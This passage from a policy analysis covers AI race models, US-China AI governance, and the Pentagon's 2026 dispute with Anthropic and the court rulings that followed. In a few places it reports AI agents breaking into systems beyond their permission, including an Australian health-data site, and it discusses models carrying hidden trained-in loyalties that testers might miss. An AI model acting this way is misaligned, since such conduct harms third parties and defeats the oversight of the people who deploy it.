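| Separate home companies | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Home companies merge, foreign gap stays at 0.3 | none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
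| Home companies merge, foreign gap shrinks to 0.1 | none | 0.11 | 0.11 | 89% |
| Separate home companies under a common safety rule | none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |

The merger helps because it removes the rival that was keeping safety low. But if the foreign state responds by speeding up its work until the gap is 0.1, the result is worse than if the companies had stayed apart. The break-even point is a gap of 0.225, so the merger backfires if it makes the leader lose more than a quarter of its foreign lead. The merger could also increase the foreign state's enmity (e), for example by putting the work under military command. Raising e from 0.9 to 1 would lower the limit from 0.33 to 0.30, even if the gap stayed the same.

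If the foreign gap had been 0.2 from the start, the foreign limit would have been 0.22 and the merger would have achieved nothing. A home merger removes only home rivals, who may mind losing to each other much less than a foreign government would mind losing.

A smaller gap between rivals can reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a bitter rival that is slightly behind is willing to risk deploying the unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if that rival catches up. The 89 percent figure therefore depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the leader is the one who has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

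A safety rule can raise the leader's safety as much as the merger does in this example. Suppose the law requires both home companies to keep s at 0.33 or above. The home rival could overtake a leader at 0.33 only by cutting its own safety below 0.24, which would be illegal. The leader can therefore raise its safety to the foreign rival's limit, as the merged project did. A lower minimum of 0.24 would also be enough to stop the home rival from overtaking.

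A much stricter rule could backfire. If the law required safety of 0.5, the foreign rival could win with safety just below 0.2, for a risk of about 80 percent. If the law required complete safety, the rival could win with safety of almost 0.7, for a risk of about 30 percent. That is the safest result so far, but a home government with an enmity of 0.9 would value it at only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, compared with 0.33 for winning the more dangerous race. A merged project that tried to be more careful than 0.33 would face the same problem.

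Both countries would gain from a rule that required complete safety from both. The leader would win without any risk of disaster and get 1, and the foreign rival would get 0.1, compared with 0.33 and 0.033 in the race after the merger. But the model assumes that everyone can observe s, and as Khan noted, experts cannot yet measure the risk of losing control of a real model.

### Pooled compute, bureaucracy and theft

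The change in the foreign lead in the example is only an assumption. In their paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson discuss what might lengthen or shorten the lead.

A merged project would have all the companies' chips, so it could train larger models and pull further ahead. It could then use some of that lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. In the worked example, increasing the foreign gap from 0.3 to 0.45 would raise the safety limit to 0.5.

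Several things could cancel this advantage. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer teams could mean fewer new ideas. China might pool its own companies' chips or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And leaders set on beating China might still refuse to slow down even with a lead.

A merger also wouldn't necessarily end all racing at home, because teams inside the project could compete with one another for chips and promotion. Government rules could also have reduced racing between the separate companies before a merger. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to reduce racing between Western projects, but perhaps not by much. They think racing with China would probably intensify, though they are unsure.

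The number of Chinese models gives some reason to take foreign rivals seriously. In a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Chinese organisations produced 79 and American organisations 68, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain. Merging the American projects would leave this Chinese development untouched, though a count of releases does not measure how far behind the Chinese models were.

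If a rival stole the leader's model weights, the gap would shrink at once and the safety limit would fall towards zero. A merged project would have fewer systems to secure, a larger security budget and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined.

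Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the thefts are independent, and any company's weights would be equally useful to the thief. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Replacing the companies with a single project would reduce the risk of theft as long as the project's chance of losing its weights stayed below 41 percent. The project could therefore be considerably easier to steal from than any one company and still be an improvement, although a single theft could expose all the companies' secrets.

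Hadshar and Davidson find the overall effect of merging AI projects unclear. They think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing the model weights than to stop China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to attack. They also think that if a government instead required separate companies to have strong security, the companies might accept the cost because they expect to profit from advanced AI.

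### Competition that raises safety standards

A merger would also end any competition that makes AI safer. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competing companies expose each other's faults, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

If customers prefer safer products, precautions set a company back less in the race. If home customers rewarded precautions so strongly that precautions slowed a home company only half as much, the home rival's limit in the worked example would double from 0.25 to 0.5, and the foreign rival's would be higher still. The risk with separate companies would then be 50 percent. A merged project with no customers to win would get no such reward, so its risk would still be 67 percent.

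Pharmaceutical companies compete with each other and still maintain high safety standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, liability for harm, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. It finds these conditions largely missing in AI, where customers struggle to judge safety and may care more about what a model can do.

Competition is likely to improve the everyday reliability of AI models more than technical control over them. A bank will probably leave a supplier whose model leaks the bank's client data. But it has no good way to tell whether a model would resist being shut down, and most of the harm from a loss of control would fall on other people. If there were still several suppliers, published government tests could help customers compare them on risks they cannot judge for themselves.

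### What newer models add

Later models of AI races mostly support the view that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

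The effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving each more computing power can make AI safer, because the firms can put resources into both speed and safety. This supports pooling computing power when projects merge. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a competitor can help if it is a public project that puts safety first, since private firms may respond by being more careful.

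*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how large these effects might be. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize but has less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

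A lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here V is how much the month would reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of danger in which 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with the number of labs because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of the other labs.

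With Gan's figures, a lab in a three-way race delays by a month only if the delay is worth at least 0.083. With two labs, the threshold is 0.05. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, it is 0.0025, because no lab gains on another.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
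| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

With N = 1, the formula reduces to r, so a single lab with no rivals would have the same hurdle as labs under the common rule. Here too, a rule can achieve everything a full merger can. But most of the benefit comes from a delay of more than four years. A government that would tolerate only one extra year would get a result similar to merging three labs into two.

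Gan takes the 75 percent risk for three racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to it, so the percentages are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A rival that ignored the rule could overtake all the labs during a four-year delay like the one in the worked example.

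What a rule requires also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions always reduce speed, so a safety rule is also a speed limit. In Gan's model, which separates the two, making every lab devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs also put more into capability research. If the labs also advance at a common pace, the risk is 4 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how safer technology similarly encourages states to take more risks with it. To lower risk as much as a merger would, a government would probably have to control how fast companies advance as well as how much safety work they do.

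Gan finds another way to end the race without a merger. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever the labs published.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a lab can lead its competitors to slow down by convincingly committing to caution itself. In Gan's model, when one of three labs chooses to almost stop capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

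Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, they can keep to a safe pace but cannot both race indefinitely. In between, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Two profit-seeking firms could therefore keep to a safe pace without a merger or a government order.

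*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. Waiting does not protect a careful developer from a careless one's mistakes, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a reason to hold back because each can see the other slow down and respond. This restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its best models until release, because it can build a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a cautious rival. A secret government project would make this kind of restraint harder between countries, even if it ended the race at home.

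An experiment suggests that people respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

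Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance.

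The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone. It also did not vary the number of competitors. The results do suggest that a rule preventing the first unsafe move could also prevent some of the unsafe moves that would have followed, without merging the players.

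## How China's government steers its AI companies, and how each side reads the other

In these models, the American labs' foreign rival is China. Chinese officials already have far more power over AI companies than American officials do, yet China's leading labs remain private or partly private. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize companies it can already direct.

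### Permits, chips and party channels

In practice, a Chinese company needs clearance from regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. Chinese officials can therefore delay a release under standing rules, whereas American officials had to improvise when they restricted Fable 5.

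Officials also influence companies through chips and contracts. According to the Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, evaluation of models and a national system for monitoring and distributing computing capacity. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in computing and to work with others on open-source models and robots. The state could become a private lab's source of chips, biggest customer and main industrial partner without owning any of its shares.

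Other pressure on companies rarely appears in published rules. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and officials give informal instructions, known as administrative guidance, that leave a company with no published order to challenge. In 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

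### What Chinese regulators test for

Regulators could use the approval process to stop a model that might escape human control, but the published tests mostly concern the text a model produces. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, sets tests for such duties. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The standard lists political content first among the risks, ahead of discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights.

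Under the 2024 standard, developers should also be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for AI that helps with malware or biological or chemical weapons. The standard sets no pass mark for any of these risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in 2025, covers loss of control at greater length, but companies do not have to follow it.

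The 2023 measures have another gap: they do not cover models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese model that regulators have never seen could break into another company's systems during research, as OpenAI's models did. The new five-year plan calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, which could close this gap if detailed rules follow.

China therefore has something close to the blocking power that Amodei wants for the United States, but it mainly tests what models say. This testing does little for technical control, and it weakens political control because the officials who decide what a model may say about the government are not accountable to voters.

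### Why Beijing leaves its best labs in private hands

The Cairo Review's explanation is that seizing a lab could ruin what makes it valuable. The best Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, paying customers and the freedom to try new designs quickly. If the state took one over, its top researchers might leave and its managers might spend their time reporting to officials. The lab could then fall behind even if it had priority access to the state's chips.

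Official policy fits this explanation. Planning documents include promises to pay talented staff better, make it easier for them to move between companies and research institutes, and support private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the Party's commitment to private business. The government's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, public services and science, a goal better served by many competing suppliers than by one secret laboratory. The official slogan "self-reliant and controllable" refers to depending less on foreign technology and having systems the state can govern, whoever owns them.

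The Cairo Review names five developments that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- One lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a disaster, such as a serious cyberattack, or to large-scale unrest, or spreads politically sensitive information that censors cannot contain.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its supply of computing power.
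- American or allied labs reach a dangerous new level of capability while China still depends on private firms with other priorities.
- Chinese labs move their computing out of the state's reach, for example to data centres or cloud services abroad.

Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with stricter licences, compulsory access to models and direct instructions, and would take ownership only if these failed. Only one of the five concerns AI safety, and it groups a biological attack with an embarrassing leak. The Cairo Review suggests that American progress may be the most important of them. If so, a crash programme in the United States could prompt China to start the state project that the programme's supporters say they need to beat.

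American chip policy may already be making Chinese labs more dependent on their government. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. A lab that can no longer rent chips abroad has to rely more on computing power in China, where the government has more say over who gets it.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

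Rendall and colleagues doubt that China's government is racing, meaning that its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first. They do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can benefit when the US government fears a foreign rival.

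Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their best models, which a state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably forbid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving models away helps a lab that is behind win users and attract engineers, and the lab could stop if it took the lead.

Others are sure that China is racing. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, told Reuters at the time that it was racing towards AGI. The American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves refer readers to an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plans are good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence of the government's main aim, just as OpenAI's ambitions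 did not amount to American policy.

People often cite the quality of Chinese models as further proof. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business website Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In blind comparisons of models' answers, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. That 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. But many of the questions people ask are too easy to show a difference between two strong models, and a popular chatbot may be much worse at other tasks, such as automating AI research.

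A country that follows well would also end up a close second. In September 2026, according to the same commentary, three US government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is true, the distillation shows determination to keep up, but it is a poor way to get ahead because the follower learns mostly what the leader's model can already do.

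China's chip purchases also suggest that its government cares more about long-term independence than about reaching superintelligence first. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, and that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that put reaching superintelligence first above everything else would probably buy every H200 it could get while its own industry caught up, rather than accept the delay.

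On balance, the public evidence fits a government that wants AI for growth and independence, and some companies with larger ambitions, though it does not rule out a secret project. It would do little to reassure an American lab, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a rival close behind forces the leader to cut its precautions whether or not the rival's government has announced a race. China's aims matter more for diplomacy, because a country that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would give up less by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could change those aims.

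### How each side reads the other

According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts treat Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the presence of its engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) as proof that Washington will overrule a company's principles once AI becomes vital to American power. Earlier events fit this interpretation, such as a former NSA head joining OpenAI's board and Biden's use of a defence law to make AI companies report to the government.

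American AI executives have added to the impression by comparing their technology with nuclear weapons. Americans usually hear this as a plea for regulation, but officials in Beijing, who already assume that the labs and the US government work closely together, may take it as a statement of what that government intends to build. Amodei has also argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian states in AI. The Cairo Review objects that this ties the case for safety to the case for holding China back, so Beijing comes to see safety standards as another means of containment. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the nuclear comparison because the same chips run video games and medical scanners. He had a commercial interest in rejecting it, since treating chips like nuclear weapons would mean not selling them to China.

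Chinese state media present the US military as reckless with AI. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising an "AI-first" fighting force. It pairs this with a near miss that CNN revealed in September 2026. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to help write a report, which wrongly said that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material, and the military prepared to board the ship. Huxiu's commentary adds that the ship was Chinese, that the analyst's report said it was taking weapons parts to Iran, and that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

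American analysts often regard China's private labs as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review disagrees, and says there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military industry, whereas the American military and intelligence agencies already use models from American labs. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese lab Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying that it helped to modernize China's military, which Zhipu denied. American officials also have to consider what Beijing could order its labs to do in the future, because a Chinese lab would find it much harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

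Each side is partly right about the other, so this is more than a security dilemma between two governments that only want to protect themselves. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. A Chinese official who learned of this would be right to feel less safe. Better communication can correct false beliefs about a rival, but threats like this one would remain even when both sides understand them.

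In the Cairo Review's view, the restriction of Fable 5 showed foreign governments and companies that Washington could cut off an American model at short notice without having to explain why. A Chinese open-weight model doesn't carry this risk, because users who have downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever either government decides. If foreign users switch for this reason, a measure meant to keep a dangerous model under control will have moved them to models that nobody can withdraw or update.

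Chinese models have gained users. Huxiu's commentary gives figures for OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from many companies. American models accounted for 76 percent of use there in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models were handling about three times as much text as American ones. But developers on OpenRouter are not typical customers, because they can switch easily and care about price. The figures also do not show how many left American models because they feared US intervention.

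### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2023, when their leaders agreed in San Francisco to open a dialogue between governments. CCTV's chronology lists a first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.

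At their Washington summit in September, they went further and set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government's statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

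Because negotiators met in New York two days after CNN's story, Huxiu's commentary suggests that the ship incident led to the warning channel. Neither government has confirmed a link, and the two presidents had already agreed on AI talks in May. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command. Before the Washington summit, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily had reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that the two sides would also seek common ground on AI agents that escape control.

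The warning channel was still vague two months after the summit. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood it was already running. A week earlier, Huxiu's commentary had described it as only a concept, with no agreement on who decides what counts as a serious threat. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

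A government also cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health-data site. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the site had been Chinese, no warning would have gone over a hotline all summer. For such a channel to work, companies would have to monitor their own models and report incidents quickly to officials, but the United States ended mandatory federal reporting in 2025.

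Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position while the United States is ahead, because any common limit would constrain the leading country first.

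The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that people must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This goes further than the Lima statement, which promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The ship incident also suggests that the promise is too weak. People were involved throughout, and they nearly boarded the ship because they believed what the chatbot had helped to write. An analyst prevented the mistake by checking the evidence, which the agreement, as Bessent described it, does not require.

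None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. In June the Cairo Review predicted talks that would help manage crises but barely affect the competition, and so far that has been accurate. Some in the industry want more. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body that could include China, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

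The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts told CNA that the new chip limits would test the friendlier relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

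## When US officials intervened: the Pentagon dispute and the restriction of Fable 5

The US has no permit system like China's, but in 2026 American officials twice used other laws against Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on how the military could use its models, and the Commerce Department later made it restrict access to models it had just released.

### Two limits in a contract

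The fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

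The limits were written down, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. It would probably have learned of a breach only if someone inside the government had told the company.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

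Amodei's objection on weapons was mainly technical. He said Claude could not yet do this work reliably, and a mistake could be grave. His objection on surveillance was also legal, because AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could compile a file on every owner. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against a practice that lawmakers did not foresee. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a failure of technical control.

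### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

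These threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the other that the military can't do without it. They make more sense as bargaining pressure than as assessments of risk.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

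About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government had never before applied to an American company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that ban, a company that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling.

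OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause and relied on safeguards around its models. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost a customer to OpenAI. Software safeguards can be stronger than Anthropic's contractual limits in one way, because a model can refuse a request, while a contract that the supplier cannot monitor depends on the customer's honesty. The safeguards would be weaker if the Pentagon could have them removed for any use it considered lawful.

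The blacklist also worried customers outside the government. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the blacklist would mean for them, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Officials did not act as if they feared the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. By May the administration was defending the label in court while working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

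### Two courts, two answers

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's use of them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
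| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: judges leave the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Lin's August order found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before anyone used it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

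Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could not be trusted because it might secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a future model before delivering it. This worry is more serious than the one in the memo. It resembles the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that outside testers could miss such a change. But it applies to every AI supplier, and officials' main stated reason for distrusting Anthropic in particular was what the company had said in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

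Lin's finding about the government's motive is open to some doubt. Hegseth first threatened the label two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract clause, so Anthropic might have been punished even if it had refused privately. Lin replied that the press was already covering the dispute by then, and that Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. The official account has a bigger problem, because Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. The government's lawyers said the risk of secret changes existed whatever the contract allowed, so a signature would not have reassured anyone who really feared sabotage.

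Lin distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a ruler. A customer can choose another supplier, and courts allow the government some control over its contractors' conduct and speech. But ordering every agency to drop a company, and telling private firms whom they may trade with, went beyond a customer's power. In March she had written that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

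In court, the Justice Department described the ban much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the Section 3252 label, contractors could sometimes even use it to write software for military systems, so those who had dropped Claude because of Hegseth's announcement had gone further than the government's position in court required.

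The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April, it refused to suspend the label after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of the model, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

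In September Katsas and Rao upheld the label. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas and Rao's point in May is true of every frontier model. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, a defence secretary could exclude any AI company that refused a demand. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing by the full court, where it says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry trade association, objects on similar grounds in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands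 the Range of Activities* (2026). But the ruling has a narrower practical effect than these warnings suggest. It covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

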